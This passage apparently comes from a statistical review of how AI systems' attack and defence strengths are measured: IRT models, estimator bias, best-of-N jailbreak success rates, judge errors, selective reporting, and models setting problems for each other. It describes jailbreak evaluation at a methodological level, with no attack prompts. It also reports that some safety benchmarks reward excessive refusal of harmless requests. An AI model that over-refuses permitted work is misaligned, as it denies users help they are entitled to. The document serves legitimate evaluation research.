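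Other studies show that the score can depend heavily on how defence is defined. *BountyBench* (2025), a set of tasks built on real security bounties, asks agents to patch a specific flaw. Three commercial coding agents succeeded on 87.5% to 90% of the patching tasks and 32.5% to 57.5% of the exploit tasks, and *BountyBench* concludes that they are "more capable at defense". In *CWE-bench* (2026), by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, the agent has to audit the software without being told what the weakness is, where it is or how many places it affects. That should be much harder for an equally skilled agent than patching a specific flaw. In contests run by Balassone and colleagues, defenders patched 54.3% of the time and attackers broke in 28.3% of the time, but the defenders' lead disappeared once patches had to meet operational requirements.

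*BountyBench* supports the narrower claim that the commercial agents were much better at patching than agents the researchers built, but no better at exploiting. The researchers' agents scored 35% to 60% on the same patching tasks and 37.5% to 67.5% on the same exploit tasks, so the comparison does not depend on how difficult the tasks were.

"Defence" may not be a single ability either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of language models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance in those abilities, and three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests were usually worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, so a system could earn a high defence score partly by refusing too much.

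### Tasks that belong to an author or a target

Many tasks come in groups. Several flaws may sit in the same program, and several puzzles may have the same author. A nested model gives each task a difficulty with two parts:

difficulty of task t = d_j + e_t, with e_t drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread τ

Here j is the author or target that the task belongs to, d_j is the general strength of that author or target, and e_t is the task's deviation from it. If the tasks are flaws in a program, d_j describes how well its developers protected it in general. If the author is an AI system that sets puzzles for others, d_j is its attack strength. An ordinary benchmark has a single author, so its d_j is the average difficulty of its tasks.

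Under this model, an author's rating needs many tasks. Even if we knew every task's difficulty exactly, the estimate of the author's strength would have a standard error of τ/√m, where m is the number of tasks. With τ = 1.5, that is 0.87 for 3 tasks and 0.27 for 30. Adding solvers improves the difficulty estimates for existing tasks but cannot reduce the standard error below τ/√m.

*Random Item IRT Models* (De Boeck, 2008) treats a new test question as a draw from a population of possible questions. It also lets difficulty depend on the question's properties, plus an error term because those properties almost never explain difficulty completely. For security tasks, an obvious property is the type of weakness, which can affect attack and defence differently. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program uses memory after releasing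 it, but repaired only 11 of them.

### The bias from few attempts per task

A simpler approach is to give every task its own unconstrained difficulty and estimate all the difficulties and abilities together by maximum likelihood. If only a few systems attempt each task, this exaggerates the differences between the systems, and adding more tasks does not correct it.

The case of two systems shows how. Suppose P is 1 logit stronger than Q, and each attempts thousands of tasks once.

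1. On some tasks, both succeed or both fail. The best-fitting difficulty there is infinite in one direction or the other, and those tasks provide no information about the gap.
2. On the others, exactly one system succeeds. Whatever the difficulty of the task, the odds that it was P are e to 1, or 73%.
3. The best-fitting difficulty for each of these tasks is midway between the two abilities. The fitted probability that P succeeds is then σ(gap/2), and so is the probability that Q fails.
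4. The likelihood is highest when σ(gap/2) equals 73%, which makes the estimated gap 2 logits.

The estimate is twice the true gap, and more tasks do not help because each brings another unknown difficulty. *JMLE is inconsistent!*, a page in the manual for the Rasch-model program Winsteps, gives the same example and corrects estimates from larger tables by multiplying them by (n − 1)/n. In a benchmark, n is the number of systems that attempt each task, so the estimated gaps are about 25% too large with 5 systems and about 5% too large with 20. Chen and colleagues explain that the bias vanishes as the numbers of systems and tasks both grow, and Peng and colleagues proved that this holds even when most cells in the table are empty. Reruns also reduce the bias because they help to determine each task's difficulty.

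The bias can distort comparisons between attack and defence. If two systems attempt each exploit task and 20 attempt each patching task, the estimated gaps between systems will be about twice their true size in attack and nearly right in defence. An analyst might then conclude that systems differ far more in attack than in defence.

Random task effects avoid the problem. The analyst treats task difficulties, like the strengths in the hierarchical model, as draws from a normal distribution, and averages the likelihood over each task's possible difficulties. A group of tasks of any size then adds only two parameters, a mean and a spread. De Boeck points out that psychologists usually do the opposite, treating people as a random sample and questions as fixed. That works for measuring questions, but measuring people requires generalising over questions.

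This method assumes that the choice of systems for a task doesn't depend on its difficulty. If organisers save their hardest tasks for the strongest systems, the model will underestimate those systems unless it accounts for which tasks came from the hard group. Simple comparisons can be made without using task difficulties. In the example of P and Q, the analyst can take only the tasks that exactly one of them solved and calculate log(73/27), which gives the correct gap of 1. Rasch's test of his misreadings model uses the same idea.

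### Sharp and blunt tasks

Tasks also differ in how well they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination g to the Rasch model:

P(solver succeeds) = σ(g × (s − d))

A solver whose ability is 1 above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if g = 2 and 62% of the time if g = 0.5. A correct answer to a sharp (high-g) task therefore counts for more. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. Suppose a test has two tasks of difficulty 0, the first with g = 2 and the second with g = 0.5. A system that solves only the first gets an ability estimate of 0.86, compared with −0.86 for a system that solves only the second.

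Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to results from up to 192 language models and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks. Low discrimination can be a sign of a bad question. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely to be marked wrong. According to a consensus of strong models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions, out of about 19,000, were mislabelled.

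The discrimination of a single task is much harder to estimate reliably. A task that happens to separate the tested models perfectly gets an infinite estimate. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Adding prior distributions raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, warn that querying the same model many times doesn't make up for having few models, because it adds no independent respondents.

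Discrimination also changes when the test changes. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted the model separately to translations of the same questions. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical order), agreement between languages was 0.42 to 0.66 for the order of difficulty but only 0.13 to 0.32 for the order of discrimination. On a multilingual knowledge test, half of the questions, chosen by difficulty alone, reproduced the full test's ranking of models almost exactly. Using discrimination as well to choose the questions lowered the correlation with that ranking to 0.83.

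Attack and defence ratings often rest on 20 systems or fewer, so it is sensible to give all tasks in a benchmark the same discrimination or to put a strong prior on it. Discrimination also makes the two roles harder to compare, because it stretches or compresses the scale. GPT-5.5 leads by 2.0 in exploits and 0.1 in repairs, but part of that difference could arise because the exploit tasks had higher discrimination. The two-parameter model also cannot represent a system that is good at one kind of task and bad at another, because, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* explains, the model ranks systems in the same order on every question.

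### A design with real repetition

Real repetition requires new tasks for each pair. One system writes a task, the other attempts it, and then they swap roles. Each pair repeats this several times, as in the puzzle duels of *The Token Games*. The systems write each task in a fresh session, because a system that writes 20 tasks in one session may make them all variations on a single idea. Every result is then a new draw from the pair's distribution, and 250 attempts give 250 independent outcomes instead of 74.

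Running a task more than once is worthwhile if new tasks are expensive relative to attempts. With the correlations that Zhou and colleagues measured, a second run is worthwhile when a new task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five runs per task are best when it costs 70 to 90 times as much. They also recommend running some tasks two or three times as a pilot, because the within-task correlation cannot be estimated from a single run of each task.

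Organisers can also save money by giving each author's tasks to all the solvers. Using the same tasks makes comparisons between solvers more precise. In one of Miller's examples, it cuts the variance of the difference between two models by a third. But each author's rating is then based on fewer tasks, and the analysis needs the nested model.

Unlike a fixed task, a live opponent can also test whether a defence survives an attacker who adapts to it. Heldt and colleagues tested further exploits after a defender had stopped the first one, and another exploit worked in 92 of 524 cases. But the rounds are not independent if each side remembers the previous ones and the software keeps its patches. The study's 576 rounds came from 84 continuing histories, so the number of independent results is closer to 84. To get independent matches, the organisers would have to restart both systems and restore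 the original software each time, or count a whole history as one match.

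## Can published scores and success rates be pooled in one fit?

A factorised rate model treats every cell in a results table as coming from the same kind of contest, but published success rates can differ in how many tries the attacker had, who judged the outcomes and which results the researchers chose to report. Researchers may still want to pool results from different papers because few groups have the resources to fill a large table themselves. The attacker-defender graph may also be well connected, because many papers attack the same popular targets.

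*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. The paper's analogy is comparing the two-year survival rate on a new drug with the three-year survival rate on an old one, which would not be a sensible comparison even with larger trials.

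### Attempt budgets

An attack success rate usually counts requests, despite its name. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, allow the attacker some number of tries at each, and count a request as broken if any try succeeds. The rate therefore rises with the number of tries. If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 25 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^25 = 40%

This assumes that all requests are equally easy to break. Suppose instead that half of them are immune and each try on the other half succeeds 4% of the time. A single try still succeeds 2% of the time on average, but 25 tries at each request break only 32% of the requests, because tries on the immune half always fail.

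| Tries per request | Broken, if all requests are alike | Broken, if half are immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 40% | 32% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

An analyst who knows only that 25 tries broke 32% of the requests cannot convert that figure to another budget. Assuming that all requests are alike would give 1.5% for a single try and 79% for 100 tries, while the true figures in this example, where half the requests are immune, are 2% and 49%. Adding a term for the budget, as football models do for playing at home, does not solve the problem. If a single try breaks 2% of requests, going to 100 tries raises the logit of the success rate by 5.8 if all requests are alike and by 3.9 if half are immune, so no single term fits both cases.

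Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models at many sampling temperatures. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature, because fewer requests had almost no chance of succeeding.

Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that gave attacks different numbers of tries. One study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method, based on the highest-scoring of 392 responses to each request, and 31% for a rival, based on a single response. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A large comparison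 of 17 attack methods had reported 88% for the best of them on the same model, also with about 50 tries but with a different judge.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the success rate at a large budget from a small one:

1. Try each request n times and count the successes.
2. Assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and find the values that make the counts most probable.
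3. Predict the share of requests broken within N tries as 1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n/N)^α, where Sₙ is the share broken within n tries.

For example, if 100 tries break 60% of the requests and α is 0.3, then 1,000 tries should break 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3 ≈ 80%. A small α means many requests are nearly immune, so the unbroken share shrinks slowly as tries increase.

They tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. From 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability, had an average error of 12.04 points because it assumes that a request that has failed on every try so far will never succeed. The new method's largest error was about 6 points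 (it predicted 82.5% where the measured rate was 88.6%). Its average error was 2.3 points with 50 tries per request and 1.3 with 200.

This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation. But the method assumes independent tries, so it doesn't cover attackers that learn from their failures. The measured rates also came from automatic judges, so the experiment shows that the method predicts the success rate that automatic judges would measure at 1,000 tries, including their mistakes.

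Feng and colleagues also found that which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another with a single try but overtook it by 15 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on the open model Vicuna. One attack method succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, and another on 64% with up to 25 responses each. When both could produce at most five, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. Not all of this is due to the budget, since the new limit also cut the second method's separate searches from five to one, and each experiment ran only once.

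A pooled fit needs either results based on the same number of tries or enough detail to convert between different numbers. Feng and colleagues' method can handle a different number of tries for each request, with somewhat larger errors. It can do so only if papers publish the successes and tries for each request.

### Judges

In large studies, the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is usually a program. If it catches a share c of the real successes and raises a false alarm on a share f of the failures, then

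reported rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If 1% of attacks truly succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report a success rate of about 5.9% (0.9% + 4.95%). Only about 15% of the reported successes are real.

When a judge counts some failed attacks as successes, the errors distort comparisons between strong defenders the most. For example, if attacks succeed 1% of the time against one defender and 0.1% against another, their defence strengths differ by 2.3 on the logit scale. The judge's success rates might be 5.9% and 5.1%, which would shrink the difference to 0.15.

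A false-alarm rate of 5% is about as good as current judges get. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on sets of 400 and 330 responses. The best judge had false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Its developers had built the first set, which may have favoured it, but it was also best on the second.

The more tries each request gets, the more likely the judge is to wrongly count it as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that even if every try failed, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would count 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 tries each. At a 5% rate, it would count 92%. Both figures assume that false alarms are independent.

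Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. All three of their evaluators had found that the model resisted all 50 when asked once. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% according to a keyword check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model that grades answers against written criteria. The researchers' own informal reading put it at about 42%. Much of the disagreement came from incoherent answers that contained no refusal.

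A single formula cannot correct published scores for judges' errors, because the errors depend on who is attacking and who is defending. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two targets, and the judge labels 80% of each target's responses correctly. The measured success rates are still 60% for the first target and 46% for the second, because the judge catches more successes and raises more false alarms on the first. A factorised model would wrongly estimate a difference in defence strength of 0.57 log-odds.

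*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence of this variation from 6,642 human-labelled responses by four models under five attack methods. On a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy varied with the attack and the target and was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were correct.

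This seems to conflict with Mu, who found that the classifier supplied with HarmBench, one of the near-chance judges, agreed with humans on 88% of responses in the first set. The difference probably comes from the samples. Mu's first set includes plain refusals, which are easy to judge, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Its accuracy figures are therefore too pessimistic for judging in general, but more relevant to rates based on many tries, where a single flagged response decides whether a request counts as broken.

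The ranking of attacks can depend heavily on the evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attack methods on three open models with the same 50 requests. One family of attacks ranked first under a keyword check, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), and last under a language-model grader, with 4 (2.7%). Among 50 of its final responses, 31 only restated the request. Another attack never succeeded under a classifier but succeeded in 37.3% of cases under the grader. So no evaluator is simply stricter than the others, and one correction term per evaluator would not reconcile their results.

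All three evaluators ranked the targets in the same order when results were averaged over the eight attacks. Vicuna was the easiest to break, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. In this table, the choice of evaluator affected attack strengths much more than defence strengths, but three models are too few to establish a rule. The study did not check the evaluators against independent human labels, so it does not show which one is right when they disagree.

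Rearranging the formula for the reported rate gives a correction:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (c − f)

In the example with a true rate of 1%, this correction recovers the 1% exactly. But if the false-alarm rate were really 4%, the same reported rate would mean a true rate of 2.2%, and at 6% the corrected rate would be negative. A better approach is to include the judge's errors in the model, by setting the reported probability to f + (c − f) × σ(μ + aᵢ − dⱼ) and estimating c and f from human labels. This needs many labels, because five false alarms among 100 human-labelled failures are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the analyst needs separate estimates for each target and attack.

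Success rates can also mislead when the judge is right, because some requests should not be on the list. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published comparison. Ten were about political activities, and they judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of these, plainly allowed answering two, and was borderline on the other seven. A model that answers permitted requests looks like a weak defender even though it has done nothing wrong.

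### Missing results

Cells left empty by chance are harmless, but choosing which cells to fill can bias the fit. According to *GardenBench* (2026), developers often publish evaluations of their own models selectively, and outside researchers have reported lower scores than the developers did on some benchmarks. Researchers who propose a new attack also have a reason to test it on targets it breaks.

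Simple averages are especially vulnerable because they depend on which tasks each system attempted. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) tested how large this problem can be by simulating 10 systems on 10 tasks, with 100 tries per system-task pair. Kang removed the results for up to 70% of these pairs and varied the gap in difficulty between the easiest and hardest tasks. Kang then compared each method's ranking of the systems with the true ranking, using the rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship.

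| Method and pattern of missing cells | Lowest average rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Averages, cells missing at random | 0.77 |
| Averages, missing cells related to difficulty | 0.24 |
| Item-response model, missing cells related to difficulty | 0.993 |

The winning item-response model was the two-parameter model, which Kang had also used to generate the data. Kang acknowledges that this design favours that model. The simulation is therefore good evidence that averages can fail badly, but not that an item-response model would rank real AI systems almost perfectly. Real systems have particular strengths on particular tasks, which the simulated ones lacked.

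The missing cells in the simulation also depended on task difficulty, which the model can estimate from other systems' results. A developer who sees the scores before deciding which to publish causes a different bias. Suppose a system takes ten equally difficult benchmarks, and its results scatter around its true ability with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale. If the developer publishes only the best three, their average will be about 0.53 too high. A system with a true success rate of 50% would appear to succeed 63% of the time, and no model fitted to the published cells could detect the bias from those three scores.

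The Heckman correction, a method from economics, addresses this kind of selection by modelling both whether a result appears and how good it is. It estimates whether results appear more often when they are better than expected. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to results from Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark scores from machine-learning papers. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation between reporting and unexplained performance reached its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. Other estimates contradicted each other, with 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation. The method works properly only with a variable that affects whether a paper reports a score but not the score itself. The study suggests page limits and dataset release dates, but nobody has yet used these to correct a benchmark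 table.

Independent reruns would be a more direct check, but they are rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

### Joining average scores

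Most papers publish only an average score for each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join such averages into one scale with the formula

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is a slope. This has the same form as the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a low slope, because its average score rises slowly as models improve.

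Ho and colleagues' table has 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, so about 19% of its cells are filled. They kept only models with scores on more than three benchmarks, so that the benchmarks had enough models in common. The fit minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Because the fit includes slopes, the scale's unit is free as well as its zero, so they fix both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

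On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variance on average, although it had been fitted to those same scores. Some models consistently depart from its predictions. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. The fit treats Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, as another measure of general capability, so it cannot show whether a model is unusually good at attack for its level.

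An average score does not show how many questions it is based on. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight, although the underlying results would be the same. Suppose a model's score on benchmark A suggests a capability of 2 and its score on benchmark B suggests 1. With equal weights, the fit puts the model near 1.5. Entering the two halves of A as separate benchmarks moves the estimate to about 1.7.

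A table assembled from many sources can include the same runs twice by accident, which makes a strength look more certain than it is. Reuel and colleagues point out that some leaderboards combine several separately maintained benchmarks, and that the same model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". The proper solution is to fit results on individual questions and include the correlation between related questions, and Ho and colleagues recommend moving in that direction. An analyst who has only averages can at least give each half of a split benchmark half the weight.

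Pooled averages can also contain a hidden best-of-N rate. If a model has several scores on a benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues take the highest. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index does the same. The research group Epoch AI runs this index, which is a regularly updated version of the method. If five settings all have a true score of 50% and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest will average about 56%. Popular models gain the most from this rule because people test them under more settings.

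### What a paper must publish

An analyst who has only headline rates can give each paper its own intercept, so that the logit of a cell's success rate is μ_paper + aᵢ − dⱼ. This removes any difference that affects all of a paper's cells equally, such as a uniformly lenient judge. It does not remove the reorderings that Feng, Nguyen and their colleagues found, which affect some attacks more than others.

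If two papers share targets but no attacker, the fit cannot separate differences in attacker strength from differences in test conditions. The easiest shared attacker to include is the unmodified request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending it with the same settings and number of responses as the attack, which also shows how much of a success rate comes from asking repeatedly.

The table below lists the minimum needed for pooling. It draws mainly on the longer list of records that Nguyen and colleagues propose and on the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues.

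| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The list of requests or tasks, with an identifier for each | Differences between lists look like differences between systems |
| Tries and successes for each request, with the rule for stopping | Rates at different budgets cannot be converted |
| Exact versions and settings of attacker and target | One row or column mixes several systems |
| The judge, its definition of success, and its errors against human labels for each target and attack | Judge errors enter the attack and defence strengths |
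| Results for unmodified requests at the same budget | Papers with no other attacker in common cannot be linked |
| Every pair tested, including disappointing results | Selective reporting inflates the estimates |
| The origin of any result taken from elsewhere | The same runs count twice |

Saving the responses would be better still, because an analyst could then score all the papers' responses with one judge. Very few published results come close to this standard. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their audit lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

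## What do models that set problems for each other show?

A study that runs every pairing itself, with one set of rules and one judge, avoids most of the difficulties of pooling published results. Two studies from 2026 did this with models that set problems for each other, treating the setter as the attacker and the solver as the defender. The rank correlation between setting and solving ability is about 0.59 in *MathDuels* and 0.81 in *The Token Games*.

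### Setting mathematics problems

Xu and colleagues tested 19 models, counting high and low reasoning effort as separate models. The newest, such as GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026. Each model wrote five problems in each of six areas of mathematics by writing instructions for itself, then a first draft, then a harder version. All the other models tried to solve each problem, and a program compared their answers with the answer from the model that wrote it. If any answers differed, GPT-5.4-high checked that the problem had a unique solution and chose the correct answer from the candidates.

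This check removed 11 of the 570 problems. Each of the other 559 had 18 solvers, for a total of 10,062 attempts. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to these attempts, with a penalty on extreme difficulties. The table below shows selected ratings on the Elo scale.

| Model | Solver rating | Author rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-high | 2214 | 1624 |
| GPT-5.4-high | 2268 | 1473 |
| GPT-5.2-high | 2047 | 1427 |
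| Claude-Opus-4.6-high | 2043 | 1307 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-high | 1944 | 1401 |
| Grok-4.20-high | 1950 | 1020 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-low | 1264 | 1226 |

The rank correlation between solving and authoring is 0.59 across the 19 models. With so few models, its 95% interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8 even if the ratings were exact. Without two of the models, the correlation would be 0.79. One is Grok-4.20-high, which is the seventh-best solver but the worst author, and the 930-point gap between its two ratings is the largest of any model. The other is Gemini-3-Flash-low, which is the worst solver but the eighth-best author.

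The problems show what a weak author does. Grok-4.20 asked for the degree of a number field that follows from a standard formula, and every solver got it right. Gemini-3.1-Pro-high asked how many groups of order 2024 have a certain property, and only 8 of 19 models succeeded, because they had to work out what the property implied before counting the groups. Problems that looked more technical were not reliably harder. GPT-5.2-high wrote an elaborate topology problem that 17 of 19 models solved, and a two-sentence question about colouring a 12-sided figure that only 11 solved.

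Four models took part at both high and low reasoning effort. At low effort, they scored 310 to 680 points lower as solvers and 127 to 416 points lower as authors. For three of the four, the drop was much larger in solving. A model's relative strength in the two roles therefore depends on its settings as well as its training.

### How the penalty affects an author's rating

Xu and colleagues rate each model as a problem setter by averaging the fitted difficulties of the problems it wrote, rather than fitting the rating directly. For the 39% of problems that every solver solved, only the penalty keeps the fitted difficulty finite.

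The fit maximises the log-likelihood minus λ times the sum of the squared difficulties, where λ is the weight of the penalty. For a problem that everyone solved, the best-fitting difficulty d satisfies

Σ σ(d − sₘ) = −2λd

where the sum runs over the solvers and sₘ is the ability of solver m. The left side is the number of failures that the model expects on the problem. As λ shrinks, the expected number of failures has to approach zero, so d has to become very negative.

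The paper describes the penalty as mild but does not give λ. The table below shows the solution for three possible values. It uses the published solver ratings and sets zero difficulty at 1228, the average author rating, because this penalty makes the average difficulty zero.

| λ | Difficulty of a problem that everyone solved | On the rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.6 | about 960 |
| 0.01 | −3.2 | about 670 |
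| 0.001 | −5.1 | about 350 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because a full refit would also move the solver ratings and the other difficulties. Still, each tenfold cut in λ lowers the difficulty of such a problem by about 300 points, half the distance between the best and the worst author.

The choice of λ can reverse the order of two authors. Suppose everyone solves half of P's problems, and the other half are very hard, rated 2000. All of Q's problems are rated 1400. With λ = 0.1, P's average rating is 1480 and P ranks above Q. With λ = 0.01, it is 1335 and P ranks below Q.

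None of the paper's checks varies the penalty λ. Its bootstrap intervals come from resampling the problems 10,000 times with the same λ, so they measure how much the ratings depend on the particular problems but not how much they depend on λ. Gemini-3.1-Pro-high's first place as an author is safe, because its problems also had the lowest raw solve rate of any author's, at 62.9%. The order of authors in the middle of the table is much less certain. Publishing the ratings for several values of λ would settle how much it matters, as would a nested model that estimates each author's strength directly.

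The verifier, GPT-5.4-high, was also a contestant and the top-rated solver, so it might have been biased towards itself. To test this, the researchers repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini-3.1-Pro-high. The two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, and on the correct answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept. They chose different answers for two problems, and each was wrong once. Gemini was also a contestant, but two competitors are unlikely to both be biased towards the same one of them.

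### Puzzle duels

Henniger and Poesia had models set each other programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. The proposer must supply a solution too, and loses the round if that solution fails. Otherwise the opponent tries the puzzle, and the proposer wins only if the opponent fails. Running the code settles every round, so the game needs no judge.

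The first version of the study, from February 2026, had 10 models. The current one has 18, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in 918 duels of 14 rounds. Each model proposed 714 new puzzles. In the table below, a solver's score is its success rate on valid puzzles, and a proposer's score is the share of all its rounds that it won. The last column shows how often three fixed models solved the valid puzzles, all of which they tried after the duels.

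| Model | Solver success | Proposer wins | Invalid puzzles | Valid puzzles solved by the fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 60.4% | 6.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 38.2% | 9.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 33.8% | 10.5% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 28.7% | 3.6% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.5% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 89.3% | 9.5% | 66.4% | 58% |
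| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 0.1% | 74.8% | 96% |

The rank correlation of 0.81 is between the first two columns, across all 18 models. The ranking is also stable, since the three duels for each ordered pairing make three tournaments, and their rankings correlated at 0.95. Single pairings were less predictable. In 61% of them the outcome was the same all three times, and in 18% each model beat the other at least once.

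Models see the history of their duel and use it. Opponents failed 16% of the valid puzzles from the first round and 26% of those from the last. The rounds are therefore not independent draws with a constant success rate, and a longer duel would probably make every proposer look stronger.

A proposer's win rate mixes two abilities:

share of rounds won = share of puzzles that are valid × share of valid puzzles that the opponent fails

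GPT-5.5 at low effort wrote harder puzzles than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opponents failed 28% of its valid puzzles, compared with 14% of Sonnet's, and the fixed models also did worse on GPT-5.5's. But two thirds of GPT-5.5's puzzles were invalid, usually because it had failed to solve them itself, so Sonnet won more rounds. Nearly all of Haiku's puzzles were valid, but nearly every model could solve them.

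A footnote in *The Token Games* describes a regression with an effect for each proposer and each solver. This is the additive attack-defence model, μ + aᵢ − dⱼ, with the proposer as attacker. It is a better basis for ratings than raw rates because no model faced its own puzzles, even in this complete tournament. Each solver's raw rate therefore comes from a different set of opponents. GPT-5.4, for example, never had to solve its own puzzles, which defeated its opponents 64% of the time.

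After the duels, every model tried its own valid puzzles again without the notes it had made while writing them, and GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of its own. If it had faced its own puzzles as often as other models' puzzles, its solver success would have been about 97.6% instead of 98.9%. The same adjustment gives GPT-5.5 97.5%, so GPT-5.4's apparent lead in solving nearly disappears.

The additive model has its own weakness here, because invalid puzzles limit how often a proposer can win. GPT-5.5 at low effort won 9.5% of its rounds as proposer, and GPT-4o lost 68% of its rounds as solver, against an average of 16%. Adding the corresponding effects on the logit scale predicts that GPT-5.5 at low effort would beat GPT-4o in about 53% of rounds. This was impossible, because only 34% of the puzzles GPT-5.5 proposed at low effort were valid. A model that estimates validity separately, and applies attack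 and defence strengths only to valid puzzles, would avoid this mistake.

The single Elo rating for whole duels also reflects skill at setting puzzles more than skill at solving them. Its rank correlations with four of the five outside benchmarks that Henniger and Poesia used are exactly the same as those of the proposers' Elo rating, and the fifth is nearly the same, so the two ratings must order the models almost identically. Solvers succeeded on 77% of valid puzzles, and the ability to write a puzzle the opponent couldn't solve decided most of the duels.

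### Why the correlations differ

The main reason is probably how each paper treats a setter that gets its own problem wrong. In *The Token Games*, the setter loses the round. In *MathDuels*, the verifier replaces the setter's answer with the correct one, and the problem still counts towards the setter's rating, although its difficulty cannot count for more than the average of the problems the setter answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, gave the wrong answer to its own question about an integral operator, which 15 of the 17 solvers answered correctly. In *The Token Games*, that mistake would have lost it the round. Checking one's own problem takes much the same skill as solving somebody else's, so a rule that punishes mistakes ties a model's results as a setter more closely to its results as a solver.

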